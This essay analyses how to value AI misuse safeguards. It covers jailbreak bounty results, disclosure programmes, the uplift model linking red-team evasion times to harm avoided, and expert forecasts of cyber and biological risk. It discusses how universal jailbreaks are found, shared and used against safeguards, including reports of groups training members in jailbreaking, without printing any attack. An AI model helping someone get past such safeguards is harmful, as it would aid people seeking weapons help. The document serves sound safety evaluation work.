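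To show with the same confidence that 10,000 users have less than a 5% chance of including at least one finder, a developer would need about 580,000 testers who all failed, which is more than any bounty will ever attract.

The public challenge allows a rough estimate. One of its 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, and at that rate about 30 of 10,000 people would find one, with a 95% interval from about 1 to about 160. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant total may leave out people who never passed it. Including them would lower the chance per person.

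The rule of three also holds only if the testers are independent. Many bounty hunters read the same forums and start with the same published methods, so 300 of them may try no more distinct attacks than 50 people with different backgrounds. The bound applies only to users who try about as hard as the testers did. People who give up after a few messages presumably have a much lower chance of getting past the safeguard.

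### One finder can supply everyone

The person who finds a jailbreak need not be the person who uses it, so a figure of ten thousand can be reasonable even though very few people want to start an epidemic. Many people attack models for fun, for reputation or out of curiosity, and some post what they find. Clymer and colleagues make this point about the period after release, when many more people can look for weaknesses than before.

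Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If they work alone, the expected number who succeed is 0.1. Now add 10,000 hobbyists with the same chance, and suppose one in ten of those who find a jailbreak publishes it. The chance that at least one jailbreak becomes public is 63%. If all 100 would-be attackers see it and can use it, the expected number with a working jailbreak rises from 0.1 to about 63, although the safeguard is as hard to beat as before.

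These inputs are invented, and a quick repair would make the result smaller. Still, the example shows why analysts can disagree about whether testers in the same exercise overstate or understate the risk.

One argument that red teamers and bounty hunters overstate the threat from real attackers is that the ordinary offender is probably unskilled and impatient. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 were the work of an expert team, and a novice might need weeks or never succeed. On this view, the time a professional needs is a cautious lower limit on the time most attackers would need.

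Those who think testers understate the risk focus on the best attacker instead. A universal jailbreak, as Clymer and colleagues define it, can be applied automatically or with trivial effort, so its users need none of its finder's skill. On this view, the risk depends on how long it takes anyone in the world to find one and share it. A few hundred law-abiding people testing for a few weeks will usually take longer to find one than the whole world would.

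Which case is stronger depends mostly on whether jailbreaks circulate. If finders keep them private, an analyst should use the time a typical attacker would need to find one. If finders publish them, the analyst should instead estimate how long it takes for a jailbreak to first become public and what share of would-be attackers would come across it before the developer fixed it. Bounties provide some evidence about the timing but almost none about the share. For the most dangerous uses of public models, it seems safer to assume that jailbreaks circulate, since one careless post is enough to make a jailbreak public.

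Evidence from real offenders could help to settle this, but little of it is public. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If the reports are right, some offenders teach the skill within an organisation, which is evidence against the assumption that attackers are lone, impatient novices. The reports don't show how many members tried and gave up, or how much the models' answers helped.

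Developers and police could learn more about real attackers from the account histories of people they catch, such as how long each person tried, whether they copied the jailbreak or devised it themselves, and whether they moved to another model. These records would correct for some of the ways testers differ from real attackers. But they overrepresent careless offenders and may miss attackers who never trigger a classifier, so they are better evidence of how the typical offender behaves than of what the most capable one can do.

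### Who pays and who may publish

The companies whose safeguards are being tested pay for most of this evidence and control much of what the public learns from it. In August 2026, AI Frontiers found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. One author of the article leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and the other had struggled to get a report heard, so the article is not neutral, but it describes the programmes' terms in some detail.

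| Programme | Who can take part | Pay | What finders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People the company accepts, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement | Bounty | Nothing without the company's express consent |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic; finders may also tell other affected companies |

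Anthropic opened the second programme when it made Fable 5 available again in summer 2026. The US government had reportedly cut off access days after the launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, and an AI Frontiers article suggests that this pressure explains the more open terms. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, one of the article's authors emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

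Non-disclosure agreements are useful because a published jailbreak can do harm before the developer fixes it, but they also put off some capable testers. One person wrote of OpenAI's 2026 biology bounty for GPT-5.5 that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". When such people stay away, the exercise tests the safeguard against a weaker group. The agreements may also stop testers from warning another company whose model has the same weakness, leaving that company to overrate its own safeguard.

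Developers also grade the submissions, usually against rubrics that outsiders can't see. A company that wants to advertise a clean result has a reason to grade strictly, and according to AI Frontiers, fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging a report at all. These motives don't prove that any company has graded unfairly, but a reader who sees "no universal jailbreak found" often can't check what the company would have counted as one.

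Unreported jailbreaks can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose that only one finder in three reports a jailbreak, while the others sell it, post it anonymously or keep it. Zero reports from 300 people then limit the chance of *finding and reporting* one to about 1%, so the chance of finding one could be as high as 3%. Among 10,000 users, that allows 300 finders instead of 100. Paid bounties probably come closer to full reporting, since finders have to report a jailbreak to collect the money. An unpaid programme gives them less reason to report, and if nobody records how many people tried, a lack of reports is hardly evidence that jailbreaks are rare.

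AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company, and publish how often jailbreaks turn up and how severe they are. That would supply much of the missing data on successful jailbreaks. To estimate a person's chance of success, an analyst would also need to know how many people tried and failed, and how many hours they spent.

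## From an attacker's lost time to harm avoided

Testing can give a developer a rough idea of how long an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. Whether the lost time prevents any harm depends on how the attacker reacts. Someone who planned to spend a fortnight on a plot may drop it, but the same delay will hardly matter to someone who has set aside a year. Clymer and colleagues built an "uplift model" to quantify this effect. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, describes the model as the link between a safeguard's test results and its effect on real misuse, and presents it as one of several possible approaches.

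### The inputs and the equations

The model covers one route to harm at a time and one kind of attacker, a novice working alone. It needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage if an attempt succeeds | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How attackers' patience is spread: the share who give up after investing time t | Experts on the threat |
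| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time t if no AI model is available | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unsafeguarded model | Experts, using tests of what the model can do |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per week with the unsafeguarded model | Experts, using tests of what the model can do |
| E(r) | Evasion cost: total time lost to safeguards in getting r requests answered | Red-team tests |

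Only the last input comes from testing the safeguards. Each red-teamer works through a set of harmful requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's). Each red-teamer's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adds time for safeguards that a separate team tested, such as account bans, then merges the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

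Experts have to estimate most of the rest by judgement, though human studies could inform the two success curves. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too much on fixed benchmarks and red-teaming, and should measure uplift directly in studies with human participants. Such a study could measure how much faster novices finish a harmless stand-in task with a model's help, but researchers could hardly follow someone through six months of preparing a real attack.

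The calculation has three steps. First, the developer estimates the risk if no AI model were available:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives expected harm per year.

Second, the developer estimates the risk with the safeguarded model, starting from the success curve for the unsafeguarded one. An attacker who has worked for r/Q weeks with the unsafeguarded model has made r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer by the evasion cost of those r requests:

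p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

This shifts every point on the curve to a later time. The new curve goes into the same formula as before:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

Third, the developer subtracts the two risks to get the uplift that remains despite the safeguards:

U = R_post − R_none.

The formula for R_none above corrects a slip in the paper, which has p_pre where, by its own definitions, it should have p_none. The printed version would make the risk without AI equal to the risk with an unsafeguarded model, so no safeguarded model could show positive uplift.

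The slip does not affect the value of a safeguard. The model outputs the remaining uplift, whereas a developer comparing safeguards wants the risk that each one removes. The developer can find this by calculating R_post with the evasion cost measured without the safeguard, calculating it again with the cost measured when the safeguard is in place, and taking the difference, which cancels R_none.

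### A worked example

Suppose one person a year attempts an attack. Half of attackers give up after 4 weeks, 30% after 12 weeks and 20% after 26 weeks. With an unsafeguarded model, 10 weeks of work gives a 1% chance of success, and less gives none. Without AI, nobody succeeds in the time they are willing to spend, so the base risk is zero.

The attackers who give up after 4 weeks never get far enough to have a chance of success. The other half do, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is 50% × 1%, or 0.5%. If a success would kill 100,000 people, that is 500 expected deaths a year. We can now add safeguards that delay the attacker by different amounts of time.

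| Time the safeguard costs | Total time needed | Attackers who last that long | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | 50% | 0.5% | – |
| 1 week | 11 weeks | 50% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 20% | 0.2% | 300 |
| 20 weeks | 30 weeks | 0% | 0% | 500 |

The one-week safeguard slows every attack but prevents none, because everyone who could spend 10 weeks can also spend 11. The four-week safeguard pushes the total past 12 weeks, so the middle group gives up. In this example, any delay up to 2 weeks removes no risk, and any longer delay, up to 16 weeks, removes the same 60%. A developer who spent heavily to raise the delay from 3 weeks to 15 would remove no more risk.

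Because of these jumps, two delays can also remove more risk together than the sum of what each removes alone. A safeguard that delays attackers by a week removes no risk by itself, but it removes 60% of the risk when added to another that already delays them by a week and a half.

### Patience decides what a delay is worth

The example can also compare three possible groups of attackers facing the same safeguard, the one that delays them by 4 weeks. In each group, half the attackers give up after 4 weeks, so the risk with an unsafeguarded model is always 0.5%.

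| When the other half give up | Risk with the 4-week safeguard | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| All after 12 weeks | 0% | 100% |
| 30% after 12 weeks, 20% after 26 | 0.2% | 60% |
| All after 26 weeks | 0.5% | 0% |

A red team would report the same four weeks in all three cases. The cases differ only in how long attackers persist, so further testing of the safeguard could not show the developer which row applies.

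Real patience presumably varies more smoothly. If the same share of the remaining attackers gives up every week, and average patience is m, a delay of d removes

1 − e^(−d/m)

of the risk, however long the attack takes without safeguards. This assumes that the delay is the same for everyone and that the base risk is negligible.

The US National Institute of Justice's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008) reports an average planning cycle of 92 days for ten attacks by international terrorists on American soil, and 14 days for environmental terrorists. The same safeguard gets very different values depending on which average is used as a stand-in for an attacker's patience.

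| Delay | Risk removed if average patience is 14 days | Risk removed if average patience is 92 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 1% |
| 1 week | 39% | 7% |
| 4 weeks | 86% | 26% |
| 20 weeks | nearly 100% | 78% |

The averages are poor estimates of how long attackers would persist, and they are mostly too low, because they record only how long attackers took. An arsonist who needed two weeks might have kept going for twenty weeks. A few long plots also distort the averages. The National Institute of Justice mentions extremists who spent several years planning to destroy New York landmarks in the 1990s. For anyone planning mass killing, the right-hand column may therefore be more accurate than the left, and it may still overstate the benefit of safeguards.

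Lone attackers also tend to start early. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) covers 55 of them in Europe and North America and reports that preparation typically began months or even years before the attack. Most of them used guns or tried to build explosives, which take less sustained technical work than a biological weapon. The sample also includes only people who attacked or whom police arrested at an advanced stage, so it leaves out anyone who lost interest after a fortnight, and those are the people a modest safeguard would stop.

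The most persistent groups hardly respond to delay. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside any state, and repeated failures did not dissuade it, according to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. The uplift model leaves such groups out because it covers only novices. A developer who used it to claim that a safeguard had removed most of the risk from biological weapons would be claiming too much.

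*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for open-weight models, whose users can strip out the safeguards. It divides users into opportunistic users, some of whom are deterred by a removable safeguard, and sophisticated users, who remove it. The benefit is the share of opportunistic misuse deterred times the harm opportunistic misuse would do, and the drawbacks include the friction the safeguard adds for defenders. A safeguard that any expert can remove may therefore be worth having if enough of the harm comes from people who would not bother to remove it.

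### Hours in the tests, weeks in the model

The measured delays look tiny if attackers are willing to spend weeks. The longest time to a universal jailbreak that Davies reported was 7 hours. A delay of that length would remove no risk in the worked example.

But the model uses the time lost over the whole attack, which depends on how often the attacker must find a new jailbreak. Suppose an attacker makes 5 requests a week for ten weeks, or 50 in total. If the attacker spends 7 hours finding one universal jailbreak that works for all of them, the total delay is 7 hours. If the developer fixes each jailbreak so quickly that the attacker must spend another 7 hours on every request, the delay is 350 hours, or nearly 9 weeks of full-time work. The attack then takes about 19 weeks, and the risk falls from 0.5% to 0.2%. A test that stopped at the first success would give both safeguards the same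 score.

This is why the evasion cost is a curve by number of requests. It also means that the request rate, Q, affects the estimate more than it seems to. Clymer and colleagues advise setting the rate at an upper bound to keep the estimate cautious. That is sensible when the rate determines how many answers an attacker could use before the next repair, but it can have the opposite effect in the equation that shifts the success curve. If the analyst assumes 10 requests a week instead of 5 and changes nothing else, the attacker needs 100 requests, loses 700 hours, and must work for over 27 weeks. The estimated risk drops to zero, although the safeguard is the same. When each request takes time, a low rate is the cautious choice in that equation.

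A developer also can't use the average delay. The paper defines the evasion cost as a random quantity, since some people find a way through much sooner than others, but its equation treats the cost as a single number. Suppose half of attackers get past a safeguard immediately and half need 8 weeks. The average delay is 4 weeks, which in the example would leave a risk of 0.2%. The correct method is to calculate the risk for each group, 0.5% for the first and 0.2% for the second, and then average the two to get 0.35%. Averaging the delay first would double the apparent benefit, from 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points.

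### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year. Attempts are independent. AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Attackers send a safeguarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unsafeguarded one. Attackers also aim for a fixed number of requests a day, with little to gain from more. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

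The even spread over the year does little harm to a yearly average. Others are more troublesome.

**Independent attempts.** Expected harm adds up across attempts whether or not they are independent, so the formula still holds. But attackers share jailbreaks, so the times they need to evade a safeguard are correlated. In the example, the safeguard that delays attackers by 20 weeks removes all the risk. If there is a 30% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak at the start of the year and it cancels the delay for the whole year, the expected risk is 30% × 0.5%, or 0.15%. Red-teamers working separately before release would not have revealed this, which is another reason to keep testing after release. The paper also simulates a sudden failure.

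In this model, a safeguard can only delay an attacker, which shifts the success curve to the right. The curve does capture gains in skill, because an AI model that makes a novice more skilled also raises the chance of success after any given number of weeks. But if the answers that an attacker extracts are worse than the original ones, the chance of success may never reach 1% however long the attacker works. If it levels off at 0.5%, even the one-week safeguard, which removed no risk in the example, removes half of it. Grading the answers accounts for some of this loss, but only by converting it into extra time.

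Safeguards can also stop novices who lack the money to beat them. Timm and colleagues class a model as strongly protected if finding a reusable universal jailbreak costs more than $5,000. The novice in the safety case has up to $30,000, so some novices could afford to beat a model near the bottom of that class, but others could not, however patient they were. An analyst could model how novices vary in budget as well as patience. A novice who could buy a jailbreak would not need to search for one, so Clymer and colleagues want the developer to buy jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

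How long attackers keep trying may also depend on the AI model. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people can't sustain the drive to attack unless the attack seems achievable. If so, quick, confident help from an unsafeguarded model could keep someone trying for 12 weeks who would otherwise have quit after four, and repeated refusals could do the reverse. If the one-week safeguard led a third of the people who would have lasted 12 weeks to get discouraged and drop out early, the risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, whereas the uplift model predicts no change. This effect would make safeguards more valuable than the uplift model implies, but its size is a guess, and failure evidently did not discourage Aum Shinrikyo.

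Delay also gives other people more time to notice an attacker. Almost half of the 55 lone attackers came into contact with the authorities while planning, often over unrelated offences. The uplift model can include this if the analyst counts an arrest as giving up, so that f(t) describes how long attackers remain both willing and free.

**A fixed number of attempts.** A model that makes an attack look feasible may also attract people who would otherwise never have tried. Suppose there would be two attempts a year without the safeguard and only one with it. The one-week safeguard in the example would then halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, entirely by deterring attempts.

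Some models of cybercrime let AI change the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it, and combines these estimates by random simulation. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), found that current AI raised the estimated chance of a successful attack in all but two scenarios. The paper also notes that attackers who waste less on failed attacks make more profit. Higher profits would presumably bring more attacks, so for crime that pays, holding the number of attempts fixed probably leaves out a large part of what AI adds. This omission matters less for mass killing, where profit isn't the motive.

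Attackers who meet resistance can make fewer requests than before. In the case where each request delays the attacker by 7 hours, 50 requests cause a delay of 350 hours. Suppose only 5 of those requests were hard to answer elsewhere, and the attacker could look up the rest in one extra week. The delay then shrinks to 35 hours plus that week, which is under 2 weeks, and the share of risk the safeguard removes falls from 60% to zero.

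The same assumption also causes an error when the base risk isn't zero. If 20 weeks with textbooks and no AI also gave a 1% chance of success in the example, the base risk would be 0.2%, because only the most patient fifth of attackers would persist that long. According to the equation, a safeguard that delays attackers by 20 weeks cuts the total risk to zero, which is below the risk with no AI at all. This happens because the equation assumes that attackers will keep trying to get past the safeguard to the end, when a sensible attacker would go back to the textbooks. The simplest fix is to use, at each point in time, the larger of the chances of success with the safeguarded model and without the model. The 20-week safeguard then leaves a risk of 0.2% and reduces risk by exactly as much as the 4-week one.

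An attacker who wastes seven weeks on the model before returning to the textbooks would run out of time, so a well-guarded model could in principle make people safer than no model. A developer would be rash to claim credit for this, because attackers can switch to other companies' models, which has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. If a rival's model gets attackers to the same point in 12 weeks, safeguards on the first model remove no risk in the example, since everyone who could have used the first model has time to use the second. To account for this, the comparison curve should include every tool still available to the attacker, but the paper defines it as the case with no AI assistant.

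### One curve or several stages

The success curve treats an attack as a single process that gets likelier to work with time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits it up instead. Its formula is

risk = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success,

and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, each one assuming that the earlier stages worked. Some stages consist of finding and understanding information, where a chatbot can help a great deal, and others consist of physical work, where it may help little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that even very large help with information may barely raise the overall chance while the physical stages stay very hard.

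That is true of the absolute chance, but a developer should be careful with this claim because a small absolute increase can still mean many expected deaths. If AI raises the chance of passing the information stage from 5% to 50%, and the chance of passing the physical stages is 0.2%, the overall chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. That is an increase of only 0.09 percentage points, but it is tenfold, and with one attempt a year and 100,000 deaths per success it adds 90 expected deaths a year.

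Splitting the attack into stages helps show where a safeguard acts, but it leaves out persistence unless the analyst works out how long each stage takes and how many attackers would see it through. The analyst could combine the two approaches by giving each stage its own time curve, but this would require many more inputs that nobody has measured.

### Threats that need only a few requests

The uplift model works best for attacks that need weeks of repeated help. Each request gives the safeguards another chance to delay the attacker, and the developer has time to fix a vulnerability before the attacker completes enough of the work. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify when a few requests can lead to serious harm.

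Suppose an intruder needs one answer, such as the location of a flaw in a particular program, and can use it within days. Evading the safeguard might take a few hours, with no further requests to add to the delay. In the worked example's population, everyone would be willing to carry out an attack that takes 1 week with an unsafeguarded model, and a safeguard would have to add more than 3 weeks before it discouraged anyone. The risk model would also exclude this intruder, because it counts only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts, so its estimate of this risk would be zero by definition.

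The argument is also harder to make when a threat is fast or can take many forms. A developer who needs a month to fix a problem can't stop harm that takes two days, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem. If there are hundreds of ways to do damage, no list of test requests will cover them. For this problem, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing on a harm that is unusually easy to get help with, or unusually close to legitimate work. They reason that users who can't get past the safeguards there probably can't do so for anything harder. That may work for some kinds of malware, but it depends on experts picking the right easy case.

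### Toy numbers and cautious ones

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but caution readers about conclusions that are highly sensitive to its details. The worked example is very sensitive to such details, since moving the middle group's limit from 12 weeks to 15 would make the four-week safeguard worthless.

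Analysts usually deal with uncertain inputs by choosing pessimistic values, but the paper warns that too much pessimism amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. Because the errors multiply, an analyst who doubles the number of attempts, the damage per success and the chance of success, all to be safe, gets a risk estimate that is eight times too high.

The cautious assumption about attackers' patience depends on whether a developer is judging the remaining risk or the value of a safeguard. A safety case addresses whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the cautious assumption there is that attackers are very patient. But delays don't deter very patient attackers. If everyone in the example persisted for 26 weeks, the risk with an unsafeguarded model would double to 1%, and the four-week safeguard would remove none of it. Assuming very patient attackers would therefore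 give the developer a reason to leave the safeguard out. Under ALARP, caution means not understating the safeguard's benefit, so the cautious assumption is one under which the delay does reduce risk.

So a developer can't use a single set of pessimistic inputs for both questions. It would do better to calculate the benefit under several plausible spreads of patience and report the range. In the earlier table, the range for one safeguard runs from none of the risk to all of it, which is uncomfortable but accurate. The number of attempts and the damage per success matter less for choosing between safeguards. They multiply every estimate for the same threat equally, so even large errors in them don't change which of two safeguards removes more risk, provided that neither safeguard changes them. Errors in the spread of patience can change which one removes more.

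## Expert estimates of the numbers nobody can measure

Six of the seven inputs to the uplift model depend at least partly on expert judgement. Analysts need experts to estimate the base risk, for example, because the historical record is too limited. Nobody has deliberately started an epidemic that killed 100,000 people in the 80 or so years since 1945. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with any yearly chance up to about 4%, so analysts can't use it to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance.

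Nuclear regulators also need probabilities they cannot measure for reactor accidents, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks experts to estimate them, a practice called expert elicitation. The estimates depend heavily on how the analyst asks the questions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Nobody can score that forecast without first agreeing how large an attack must be to count.

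### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to prevent such confusion. Each expert studies the evidence and writes down a first estimate alone. The experts then see one another's figures and discuss them with a moderator, who makes sure they understand the question the same way and share what they know. The moderator doesn't push for agreement. Each expert then revises their estimate privately, and the analyst combines the results mathematically.

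Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it on a large company's systems. They gave the experts professional forecasters' estimate that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then showed them five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams took between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, depending on the puzzle. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest one its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to think, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

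The discussion helped on the easiest puzzle. One of the seven experts first estimated 75%, then lowered it to 30% after talking to the others. The average fell from 35% to 28%, almost entirely because of that one person.

The experts, whom Murray and colleagues had split into two groups, still disagreed about the harder puzzles. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than the puzzles, so the same model would help only a little. On the fourth puzzle, the revised estimates averaged 58% in Group A and 33% in Group B.

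The two groups differ more sharply on uplift, the increase over the 25% baseline, which is 33 points for Group A and 8 for Group B. A safeguard that kept nine in ten attackers from using the model would lower the chance of success by about 30 points by Group A's estimate and 7 by Group B's.

Murray and colleagues told the experts to assume that the criminals could use the model fully, either by jailbreaking it or by having their own copy, so the experts did not estimate the nine in ten. This was a sensible simplification, but it means their answers describe the model without safeguards. Across all the experts, the chance of success rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the whole set. These increases are the most that a safeguard could remove at this step of the attack.

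### Nine cyber models without a safeguard in them

SaferAI, the AI risk management research organisation where Murray works, later applied the approach to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine types of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The figures without AI draw on threat intelligence and past cases. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a second set of security tasks.

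Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A random simulation turns these into a spread of possible yearly damages, which shows the experts' uncertainty.

None of the four factors describes the developer's safeguards. SaferAI's approach would therefore give two AI models with the same scores the same risk, even if one refused every malicious request and the other refused none. This is an odd omission for a project that criticises AI companies for being unable to say how much their mitigations reduce risk. An analyst could probably fix it by running each simulation twice, with and without a safeguard's effect on the relevant factor, but someone would have to estimate that effect. The four factors also leave out how long attackers persist, which mattered a lot in the uplift model.

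Nine human experts worked through one of the scenarios in two rounds. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and these quantities have no such limit. The disagreement matters less when a developer is choosing between two safeguards against the same attack, because errors in these quantities usually cancel out of the comparison.

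Human experts are scarce, so SaferAI also used language models to simulate them. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but they often predicted much less uplift in quantities, and therefore a lower total risk. The gap grew as the AI capability became more advanced. The simulated experts were also more confident. A developer who relied on them would tend to undervalue safeguards, particularly for the most capable models, and would get too narrow a range around the result. One human expert checked the simulated experts' figures for implausible values, but this probably wouldn't catch estimates that were consistently a little low.

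SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is. The paper also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as an unsolved problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

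### The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic

The most direct expert estimate of what safeguards achieve concerns biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions.

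| Assumption | Median expert's chance for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both protective measures in place | 0.4% |

One measure combines protection against jailbreaks with a requirement that the most advanced models have closed weights, so that outsiders can't download them. The other legally requires DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and the sequences they order.

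In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of annual risk and the package removes 0.85 of them, or 89%. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the minimum that counts under the question, the package prevents an expected 850 deaths per year, worth £1.7 billion at £2 million per death prevented.

A developer should not treat that as the value of its own classifier. The 0.4% applies to the whole package, so DNA screening may account for much of the reduction. The package also covers the whole industry, whereas a single company's safeguard leaves attackers free to use another company's model. The question also treats jailbreak protection as either present or absent, so the answer can't show whether a safeguard that holds for 100 hours is worth more than one that holds for seven.

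The scenario is also hypothetical. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will help that many non-experts by 2028, the expected benefit falls from 0.85 points to 0.17.

The fall in the median forecast can also differ from the median of the falls that individual experts expect. Suppose three experts forecast 0.4%, 1.25% and 5% without the package, and 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.9% with it. The median drops from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, which is a fall of 0.85 points. But the individual experts expect reductions of 0.3, 0.85 and 0.1 points, and the median of those is 0.3. To estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, analysts should calculate each expert's reduction first and then combine them.

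Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made a similar estimate. His model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. He assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise influenza and helps attackers plan the operation. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

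Righetti also assumes that AI, by making success look more likely, doubles the share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try. The uplift model would leave out this part of the increase. His figures exclude mitigations, so they describe the risk that safeguards could reduce. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

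### How good are the experts?

Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would hardly help to test these forecasts. The chance of no epidemic in 20 years is 82% if the yearly chance is 1%, 94% if it is 0.3%, and 99.9% if it is 0.005%, so 20 years without one would be unsurprising under any of these forecasts. Researchers can instead test the same forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner.

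Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran a laboratory trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The trial, published in February 2026, measured how many people completed all three core tasks, which included growing human cells and producing a harmless virus.

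In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the wet lab results before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts gave estimates between those of the other two groups. The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference in the trial.

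The trial was small for this purpose, with about five successes in one group and four in the other. If AI had raised the success rate to 10%, a group of 77 would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial fairly clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% would succeed, but it can't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances.

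Virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, perhaps because people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it is for a beginner. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, though. But virologists also predicted the smallest proportional uplift, from 30% to 40%, which is closer to the trial's 1.4-fold estimate than the superforecasters' doubling. The uplift matters more than either success rate when valuing a safeguard, so it is not obvious that a developer should prefer the group that predicted the rates best.

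Experts were wrong in the other direction about timing. In the July 2025 study, most participants thought no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Most participants had expected such capabilities between 2030 and 2040.

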